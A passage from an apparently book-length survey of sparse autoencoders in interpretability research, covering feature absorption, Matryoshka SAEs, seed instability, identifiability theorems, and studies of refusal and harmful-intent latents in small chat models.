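Adding three such vectors to the overall average approximates the activation for any of the sentences. To change Mary to Anna, one subtracts the vector for Mary and adds the one for Anna. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next word as it does with the activation from a sentence that contains Anna.

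An SAE might divide the information differently from Makelov and colleagues' vectors and still be useful, so they didn't require its latents to match those vectors. Each edit removed one latent and added another, using the pair that brought the activation closest to the target. They also checked how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every possible sentence could pass the test by replacing the whole activation.

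Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on these sentences preserved enough information for the model to complete the task, but were much worse for making edits than the supervised dictionary. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, came close to the supervised dictionary, and so did TopK SAEs. SAEs can therefore separate the concepts in a task quite well without labels.

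However, the researchers trained these SAEs only on this one kind of sentence. They also allowed the TopK SAE three active latents because they knew the task had three attributes. Someone exploring an unfamiliar network has neither advantage. Ordinary SAEs trained on general web text did worse at both preserving the information and making edits.

The comparison doesn't settle what GPT-2's concepts are either. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes a crucial modelling decision and a central limitation of their method. The other sets of attributes they tried worked no better, but a supervised dictionary can still be wrong in ways its makers didn't think of.

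### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE to reduce absorption. Like the Russian dolls it takes its name from, it contains smaller versions of itself. The largest one they trained on Gemma had 65,536 latents, and the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. So did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five dictionaries:

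L = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

The smallest dictionary has no room for every word, so its latents have to cover general concepts.

The example of "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smaller dictionary contains only the latent for "starts with S", and the full one adds the latent for "short". If the first latent does not activate on "short", the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it does activate, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error, while still lowering the code's total activation by 0.59. With the penalty counted once, absorption lowers the loss only when λ is above about 1.7. A penalty that large would shrink a latent of strength 1 to about 0.15, which makes it too large to be useful.

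Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a tiny model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had a latent of its own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue but also kept a latent for female names that still responded to both.

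The Gemma experiment compared the Matryoshka design with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch, rather than the exact number for each token. Both SAEs had an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

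The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, and their latents were about as easy to describe as BatchTopK latents. Training took about 50% longer, which seems worthwhile for most purposes given the large drop in absorption.

The remedy adds the assumption that concepts run from general to specific and that the general ones belong in the smaller dictionaries. Someone also has to choose the dictionary sizes. If a general concept and a specific one both fall within the first 2,048 latents, no smaller dictionary separates them, and absorption can still lower the training loss. The first-letter improvement also concerns a concept that people chose in advance because they could check it.

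According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested losses make the early latents general but don't guarantee that the same latents will appear in another training run or at a different sparsity level. An SAE that avoids absorption can therefore still learn latents that depend on its settings.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test for absorption to families of related concepts. This is useful because spelling may be an unusually bad case, since thousands of individual words can absorb each letter. The paper also measures how much other latents contribute when the main ones are too weak, so it can detect the partial absorption that the original test left out.

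Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite outcome, in which specific concepts disappear into a general one. They also call this absorption. Suppose a recipe mentions apples, bananas and pears, and an SAE must either use a latent for each or a single latent for fruit. If each active latent costs λ, the separate latents cost 3λ. The single latent costs λ plus the error from ignoring the differences between the fruits. For k specific concepts that each differ from the general one by an amount α, the single latent is cheaper when

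λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375, so a researcher would find apples, bananas and pears with λ at 0.3 but only the general category, fruit, with λ at 0.4. On artificial data, the formula predicted this switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tried.

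## Retraining with another random seed or another size

Researchers can justify choosing a particular width or sparsity level, but they have no reason to prefer one random seed to another. If a dictionary contains the network's own features, retraining with another seed should produce the same latents, perhaps in a different order.

### Two runs that differ only in the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the model's sixth feedforward layer, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

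To compare the dictionaries, they paired up the latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This can differ from matching each latent to its nearest neighbour. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 to B1 and 0.8 to B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.85 to B1 and 0.1 to B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, but it can be paired with only one of them. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a total similarity of 1.65, while the other pairing gives only 1.

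Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder directions and once on the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is far closer than chance, since two random directions in Pythia's 768-dimensional activation space are almost always nearly at right angles. But two latents this similar can still represent different things. In the example of coloured shapes, the atom for red circles has a similarity of 0.71 to the direction for red, so a comparison of atoms alone would count a "red" latent in one run and a "red circle" latent in another as the same. Even the matched share may therefore overstate how much two runs agree.

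Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so a few more runs probably wouldn't have produced matches for the rest.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. If the model does represent these citations separately, someone who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have learned that. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

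The overlap between seeds depended strongly on the SAE's settings. It fell with more latents or more active latents and rose with longer training. SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, found over 90% of latents in common.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Some of the agreement between those SAEs may come from this common starting point.

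### Which latents come back

Measuring how often a latent reappears takes more than two runs, so Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

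The average latent returned in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% were in between. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the atoms and allowed two latents to share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one to one, gave almost the same matches.

Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. The word "substring" appeared in 11% of the automatically generated descriptions of stable latents and 39% of those of unstable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 32% of the descriptions of stable latents and 4% of those of unstable ones. Given only a description, GPT-5 correctly classified the latent as stable or unstable 88% of the time.

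The researchers also switched off randomly chosen latents from each group, taking four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable latents only slightly reduced the explained variance and worsened the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage to both. The stable latents therefore account for most of the reconstruction of the activations, but someone browsing the dictionary one entry at a time won't notice this, because every latent gets one entry, whether or not it is stable.

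### Different atoms in the same plane

A latent that changes between runs is not necessarily noise. If part of a network's activity varies freely in a plane, one run might learn atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in that plane, and another might learn atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane using non-negative coefficients. But the nearest atoms in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latents match, even though both runs found the same plane. This could plausibly happen with the loop of weekdays in Llama.

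Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. The atoms of unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than those of stable ones, and the main directions found in one run described the unstable atoms of other runs well. They also trained SAEs on artificial 32-dimensional activations made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a common plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

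This explanation probably accounts for some of the instability, but it's hard to say how much. The unstable atoms in GPT-2 still spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

Where the explanation holds, researchers could reproduce the finding that a model represents something in a particular region, but whether they find a feature in a specific direction would depend on the seed.

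### Why agreement isn't accuracy

A latent that depends on the seed is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the network, but one that recurs across seeds isn't necessarily a good candidate, because two runs with the same loss can make the same mistake. PCA, for example, returns the same axes every time on the same data, up to sign, as long as no two axes capture equal variation. In the earlier example with two concepts at equal frequency, it would always find the direction halfway between them.

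Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of SAE designs suggests that choosing settings for stability could even make a dictionary worse:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

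Among the TopK SAEs, the one with the fewest active latents was the most stable. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued that most SAEs already have too few active latents, which forces them to mix features. A researcher who tuned k to make seeds agree would lower it further. The two studies used different models, so the conflict is only suggestive, but SAEs trained with different seeds could in principle learn the same mixed features.

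More training doesn't remove the instability either. In the TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Training for agreement

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the atoms they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that recurred most often. After brief further training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. During that training, some atoms moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

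Thomas Fel and others introduced archetypal SAEs in 2025. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) explain in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that every atom in these SAEs has to lie in the convex hull of the data, meaning that it is a weighted average of real activations. They report that this made the dictionaries more stable, as measured by cosine similarity.

The restriction is reasonable because it keeps atoms close to things the network produces, but it can also rule out a correct atom. In the coloured-shapes example, every picture contains a shape, so every average of pictures also contains some shape. If atoms must be averages of the raw activations, no atom can point purely towards red. The closest simple choice, the average of all red pictures, includes a third of each shape and has a similarity of 0.87 to red. Every run could find this atom even though it is slightly wrong.

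Nelson and colleagues took a different route and asked under what conditions two runs must agree. They require both the dictionaries and the codes to match. If the runs have encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′, with atoms as columns, they call the SAE nearly identifiable when

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε₁ and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε₂

for small ε₁ and ε₂. The matrix Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs.

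Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still encode an activation differently, because the activation can have two equally good codes. Suppose the atoms are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71), and two latents can be active. The activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and a + 1.41c, so one SAE could use b where the other uses c.

The ambiguity arises because a + b − 1.41c is zero, so different codes can cancel out. To prevent this, Nelson and colleagues want every code z that combines the latents active on two inputs to satisfy

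(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. Then no sizeable code can produce an activation close to zero. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct the data almost perfectly, their atoms and codes must nearly agree. The proof also needs the data to show enough different combinations of latents, so that no two always occur together.

They changed the TopK SAE in three ways to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative codes, so one latent could represent two opposite directions. They also added a penalty for overlap among atoms that may be active together and gave the encoder five steps to find a code instead of one.

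On artificial data with 4,096 known concepts, the SAE with all three changes was almost perfectly reproducible. The average similarity between matched atoms was 0.999, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary TopK SAE. The test favoured the new design because the artificial concepts could take negative values, unlike the ordinary SAE's latents.

On real activations from Pythia 160M, the results were mixed:

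| Design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the penalty and five steps | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either. None of the new designs had both lower error and more similar atoms than TopK, and the same was true for the image network DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the five-step encoder is harder to train well. Their theory explains what agreement would require, but so far their SAEs have been less successful at achieving it.

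They call reproducibility a "bare minimum" for claims about a network's true mechanism, arguing that two different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct. That is fair if each dictionary is meant to list the basic units. It is less clear that the argument applies when two dictionaries use different atoms to describe the same plane, since both can then be accurate.

### What data alone can't decide

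Nelson and colleagues compare the instability of SAEs with a problem that Locatello and others studied in 2019 in disentangled representation learning. Researchers in that field try to learn a separate variable for each factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position, without labels for the factors.

Take two independent factors, s and t, that each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

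u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2

These mixtures are also independent and have the same distribution as s and t. Any process that produces images from s and t can be rewritten to produce the same images from u and v. Even with unlimited images, an algorithm can't determine which pair is the real one without an assumption about the factors or how they produce the data.

Sparsity is such an assumption. In the earlier example with two neurons, it favours the original pair over the mixtures when only one factor is present. That example leaves open how far sparsity determines the decomposition when there are thousands of atoms and the dictionary is too small to hold them all.

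### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it can settle a great deal. They start from a postulate about the network. For every text x, the activation f(x) is

f(x) = Az(x)

The matrix A has M columns of length one, which are the atomic directions. The code z(x) has no negative entries and at most K that are non-zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed γ above zero,

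‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. Two codes with K entries each can differ in at most 2K places. If they gave the same activation, their difference v would satisfy Av = 0, and the condition would force v to be zero. The activation therefore determines which atoms are present and how strongly.

Their uniqueness theorem also assumes that the texts are rich, meaning that every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Suppose another dictionary with m atoms, at most k of them active at once, also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the same condition on its directions. The theorem shows that it must be the atomic dictionary, up to order, in any of these cases:

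- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

So no exact dictionary can use fewer atoms per text, and any smaller one must use at least twice as many for some text. The theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries that also use more atoms per text.

The coloured shapes show why the theorem requires rich data. The six separate atoms describe each picture with K = 2, while the nine combined atoms describe it with k = 1. This would contradict the theorem if the data were rich, but they aren't, because no picture is both red and blue, or both a circle and a square. The theorem doesn't apply to a network whose concepts exclude each other like this.

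Real SAEs also have too few latents and leave an error. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let p_i be the share of texts in which atom i is active, and order the atoms from most to least common. For a dictionary of size m, add up the shares of all the atoms after the m-th:

T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M

If the dictionary allows K active latents and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom with

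p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here, an atom is recovered if one latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same texts. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the condition covers more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof also requires that no atom always occurs with another.

This fits the London boroughs and rare elements missing from Claude's dictionaries, but the theorem's guarantee is very weak. If p_i falls in proportion to 1/i², the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of m, so doubling that number takes four times as many latents. The constant C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary, but with K = 32, the formulas in the proof give it thousands of digits, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any SAE that someone could train today. Peng and colleagues say that their bound isn't tight, and in their simulations SAEs recovered many more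 atoms than it guarantees. They also provide computer-checked versions of the proofs, so the postulate and the constants are more open to doubt than the derivation.

### Parents, children and absorption

A version of the theorem for hierarchies seems to contradict the results on first letters in Gemma. Peng and colleagues prove that if a parent atom is active whenever either of its two child atoms is, a large enough dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for each child, each active on the texts where its atom is active. Chanin and colleagues had proved that SAEs absorb the parent into the child.

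The two results make different assumptions about strength. Let the parent have strength p and direction a, and the child strength c and direction b. For any number λ,

pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

With λ = −1, the child's atom becomes b + a and the parent's code becomes p − c. If both strengths are 1, the parent's code is 0, which is absorption, as with the word "short". But if the child can be stronger than the parent, say with p = 0.5 and c = 1, the parent's code would have to be −0.5. An SAE with non-negative codes can't produce that, so its reconstruction would have an error.

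Peng and colleagues assume that a child's strength can exceed its parent's, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' example the two strengths are equal. Which assumption is more accurate probably varies by concept. The loss in the hierarchical theorem also has no sparsity penalty, though many SAEs are trained with one.

### Tests on two embedding models

If the theory is right, many latents in small SAEs should reappear in all larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should share latents, and parent latents that disappear as SAEs grow should eventually return. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which is useful for search. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on vectors from about 90 million texts.

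Of the 4,096 latents in one mid-sized SAE, 73% for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. A match again required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between atoms. When it instead required a correlation of at least 0.7 between the latents' activity, the shares were 60% and 66%.

The result for 4,096 latents is among the more favourable. In the SAEs with 32,768 latents, only 48% and 39% of the latents persisted, although they needed matches in just two larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues had also increased the number of active latents with width, from 32 to 128. When they used 128 for the SAE with 4,096 latents too, the shares that persisted fell to 59% and 64%. Most latents still persisted, but the exact share depends on the sparsity level.

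To test the effect of the training text, SAEs with 16,384 latents were trained on five collections of datasets. Two collections divided the datasets into those built from Wikipedia and the rest, two divided them at random, and the fifth contained all of them. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched, depending on which two collections were compared. With PCA, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%. Latents that occurred often in both collections were much more likely to match, as the recovery principle predicts.

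The comparison with PCA shows that similar data alone doesn't explain the agreement, since PCA had the same data. But PCA is a weak baseline, because its axes rotate when the balance of the data changes, as the two-concept example showed. The mismatch between collections also includes the effect of the seed. In a separate test with Gemini, 87% of latents matched between two seeds at 4,096 latents and 54.5% at 32,768. At 16,384, the seed alone may therefore account for a good part of the mismatch.

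### Did the parents come back because of width?

For the last prediction, Peng and colleagues used concepts with known hierarchies: the first one or two letters of a word, a city's country and continent, and the classification of living things from kingdom to genus. For each concept, they picked the latent that best identified it on one set of examples and scored that latent on another set. The average score at every level was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

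Words beginning with "a" show the predicted loss and return. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated Gemini's latent for "a":

| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the medium-sized SAE, separate latents responded to many of these words instead. Peng and colleagues compare such latents to molecules, because each combines the parent's direction with a child's. On their account, a small SAE has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each child, and a large one can represent the parent and child directions separately, as atoms.

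However, the SAE with 2,048 latents allowed 32 active latents, while the largest SAE allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 at every width they retested, the dip disappeared. They conclude that the dip may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument about sparsity more than the claim that width alone brings parents back.

The 2,048-latent SAE also shows a weakness in the persistence test. When the researchers used the largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms, the middle-sized SAE's latent for "a" was almost entirely the parent direction, with a weight of 0.92. It would therefore pass the 0.7 threshold, although it is inactive on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Comparing directions can miss such gaps, which absorption produces, so the somewhat lower shares based on activity are more informative.

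No SAE reliably identified a city's continent from its name, so the researchers embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead. This is a fair test of whether a latent for continents exists, but it means that people supplied both the prompts and the list of concepts in the hierarchies.

### What the unmatched latents could be

The studies of seeds report quite different levels of agreement:

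| Network | Latents in each SAE | Average share with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini embedding model | 4,096 | 87% |
| GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Gemini embedding model | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

Width seems to explain much but not all of the variation. Paulo and Belrose, who studied Pythia and Llama, also required the encoder directions to match, which lowers their figures. The embedding models produce one vector per text, while the other models produce one per token, and Peng and colleagues say the next thing to test is ordinary language model activations. Their results so far don't show that the atomic theory holds inside a model like Claude or Gemma.

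Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same trend. Paulo and Belrose say that SAEs "seem to diverge" as they get larger, because the share of latents with a match falls. In Gemini that share also fell as the width rose from 512 to 4,096 to 32,768, but the number of matched latents grew from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The number without a match grew from 42 to 14,912. Peng and colleagues would call the matched latents a growing set of recovered atoms.

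If the atomic theory is right, the unmatched latents could be real but rare features that one run happened to find and the other missed. Citations of Supreme Court cases look like a good candidate. In all three studies, rarer latents were also less likely to match, although Paulo and Belrose found quite a few frequent ones that were unmatched.

If that were the whole explanation, larger SAEs should contain many of the missing latents, since they have room for more rare features. But about half of the latents in Gemini's 32,768-latent SAE had no match in at least one of the two SAEs that were two and four times as wide. So many of these latents may be mixtures, or may each be one of several possible descriptions of the same region. The larger SAEs could also have missed them by chance if there are enormously many rare features, so the result doesn't rule out the atomic theory.

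A researcher with a single SAE can't tell these possibilities apart. Retraining can identify the latents that depend on the seed, and it takes modest compute for a small model. Agreement between different networks is a harder test. Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for Gemini and Nemotron and found about 11,000 pairs of latents with an activity correlation of at least 0.7, including latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. These pairs cover only about 8% of each dictionary, but neither a common seed nor a quirk of one network can explain them. The two SAEs had the same design and training texts, though, and either could have biased both SAEs in the same way.

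## Refusal in a small chat model

When Peng and colleagues changed the training texts, many latents no longer had a match, but matching rates don't show whether anything important is missing. To find out, researchers need to start with a known feature and check which dictionaries contain it.

### One direction and two dictionaries

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research had found a direction in their activations that tracks refusal. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) looked for this direction in dictionaries learned from the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a model with about half a billion weights. To compute the direction, they recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of 64 harmful and 64 harmless instructions, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting direction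 is similar to a simple probe because it depends on examples that people sorted in advance.

They then trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages and other documents, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format and kept all other settings identical.

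| SAE's training text | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 75% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 74% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 81% |

Each SAE does somewhat better on the kind of text it was trained on, but none of these results looks alarming. On chats, the two SAEs also scored 95% and 96% on a measure of how well the model still predicts the next token from the reconstruction.

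The refusal direction shows a much larger difference. Kissane and colleagues rebuilt the activations for the harmful and harmless instructions with each SAE and again subtracted the averages. The decoder's offset cancels, which leaves

r̂ = Σ (hᵢ − gᵢ) dᵢ

where hᵢ and gᵢ are the average activity of latent i on harmful and harmless instructions, and dᵢ is its atom. The size of hᵢ − gᵢ therefore ranks the latents by how much they contribute. The researchers took the top few from each SAE, fitted the best weights for them, and measured how far the sum was from the true direction. A single latent from the chat SAE came closer than 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined.

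They also looked at the top three latents in each ranking:

| SAE | hᵢ − gᵢ | What the latent seemed to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.55 | End of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chats | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chats | −0.79 | End of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 1.18 | Formatting markers, often at the end of an assistant's answer |
| Pile | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
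| Pile | −0.84 | End of a harmless instruction |

These labels come from a quick look at the strongest examples. The Pile SAE had a latent related to harm, but it was often active on words like "bomb" wherever they appeared, rather than at the end of a request. Someone with only the Pile SAE might have concluded that Qwen has no distinct representation of a request it should refuse. That conclusion would have been wrong because of the text the SAE was trained on, since the model was the same in both cases.

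Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on chats using activations from Qwen's base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. This SAE reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more faithfully than the Pile SAE trained on the chat model itself. For this feature, training on chat text mattered more than training on the chat model's activations, although the two models are closely related.

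The study covers one small model and one SAE design, with a single SAE for each combination of model and text. Since the latents an SAE learns can vary with the random seed, some of the gap could be due to chance. But a third chat SAE, trained only on people's instructions and on a quarter as many tokens, also reconstructed the direction better than the Pile SAE, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gap.

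### How common a feature has to be

As with the rare elements missing from Claude's dictionaries, a feature earns a latent only if the latent lowers the average loss enough. Michaud and colleagues write this average as a formula. If features point in directions at right angles and each latent serves only one feature, the average loss is

L = Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of activations that contain feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ is the remaining loss when the feature is present. In the simplest case every feature has the same strength and needs one latent. An SAE with N latents then does best by covering the N most common features and leaving out all the others.

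Strength matters too. Without a latent, a feature of strength s adds s² to the loss. With one, the best code is s − λ/2, as in the earlier calculation of shrinkage, and the loss falls to λs − λ²/4. The latent is therefore worth

p(s² − λs + λ²/4) = p(s − λ/2)²

Here is an example for refusal, with invented numbers. Let λ be 1. Suppose "harmful words" has strength 2 and occurs once in 10,000 tokens in both collections, so its latent is worth 0.0001 × 1.5² = 0.000225. "End of a harmful request" has strength 4 but occurs once in a million tokens of the Pile, so its latent is worth about 0.000012 there. If each SAE has room only for latents worth at least 0.0001, the Pile SAE learns a latent for "harmful words" but not for "end of a harmful request". If "end of a harmful request" occurs once in 5,000 tokens of the chats, its latent is worth 0.00245 there, and the chat SAE learns it.

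Kissane and colleagues give the same explanation, but they didn't count how often harmful requests occur. They cite related work at Anthropic, which added synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training mix and reported that the SAE learned more latents on the subject. This evidence is more direct because the researchers deliberately changed how often the subject appeared.

Real features overlap, and latents can mix them, so the formula is only approximate. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on artificial data whose features came in groups, some much more common than others. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common got about 2.6 times as many. One setting had ten groups of 80 features and only 80 latents. By this power law, the most common group would get about 38 latents,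 and the rarest would get one or two.

*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that, in real dictionaries, how often latents are active and how strongly they activate both roughly follow power laws. It reports exponents close to −1 for frequency, so the thousandth most common latent would be active about a tenth as often as the hundredth. The least-used latents are even rarer than the power law predicts. One would expect this if training text contains a few very common features and many rare ones, though the finding describes only the latents the SAEs learned, not the features they left out.

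Features have to appear separately in the text, as well as often. Two features that always occur together can end up as one latent, like "red" and "circle" in the earlier example, and more text of the same kind doesn't help separate them.

This is why Peng and colleagues' theorem required rich data. A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt guarantees uniqueness if the data include a suitable set of k·C(m, k)² codes, where m is the number of latents, k the number active at once, and C(m, k) the number of ways to choose k from m. Even with only two of 32,768 latents active, that is more than 10¹⁷ codes. Fewer might be enough in practice, but 400 million tokens of ordinary text are far too few for the guarantee to apply.

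Qwen's chat SAE may contain an example of this problem. Kissane and colleagues describe its main refusal latent as active "before refusal / end of harmful request". Recognising that a request is harmful and preparing to refuse it could be separate features in the model. If they nearly always occur together in the text, training does little to make an SAE separate them. To tell them apart, a researcher would need examples where only one occurs, such as harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

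### DeepMind's attempt to detect harmful intent

If the wrong text were the only problem, training on chats should fix it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this on a larger model, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 requests to detect harmful intent. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 requests from different sources, including harmful requests that looked innocent and innocent ones that looked harmful.

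On the new requests, an ordinary linear probe almost always gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one (AUROC above 0.999). The best single latent from the existing Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples. Classifiers that combined several latents did almost as well as the probe on familiar kinds of request, but less well on the new ones. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use the whole activation.

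The Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations, but on ordinary documents formatted as user messages, much like Qwen's Pile SAE. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on real chats, which helped, as it had with Qwen, but closed only about half of the gap to the probe. Training new SAEs from scratch on chats worked about equally well. Adding the requests used to train the probes to the SAE's training text made no significant difference.

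That last result is hard to explain by frequency alone, since the relevant examples had been made more common. The measurements were noisy, so the team may have missed a small effect. But the SAE's reconstructions were clearly missing some information. When the researchers trained a probe on them instead of the original activations, its score on the new requests fell by 0.048 with the Gemma Scope SAE and by 0.039 with one trained further on chats. On familiar requests, it fell by at most 0.0024.

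Smith and colleagues offer several explanations, which have quite different implications for bias. The SAE may have failed to learn a concept that Gemma uses, or may have learned it in a distorted form. Or Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE correctly has no latent for it, and the probe has found a useful mixture of many other things. As with any probe, its accuracy doesn't show which explanations are true. The team suspects that several are partly true.

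The researchers found one good use for working without a list. One of the latents that best separated the harmful and harmless training examples was for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by using punctuation. They removed this and other differences before the final comparison, which also helped the probe. They note that simpler methods can find such problems too, and that here the SAE helped them learn more about the data than about the model.

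After these and other disappointing results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority, though they still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. Failure on one task is limited evidence about the method, but detecting harmful intent is the kind of task that people who build SAEs for safety hope they can help with.

### More text or different text

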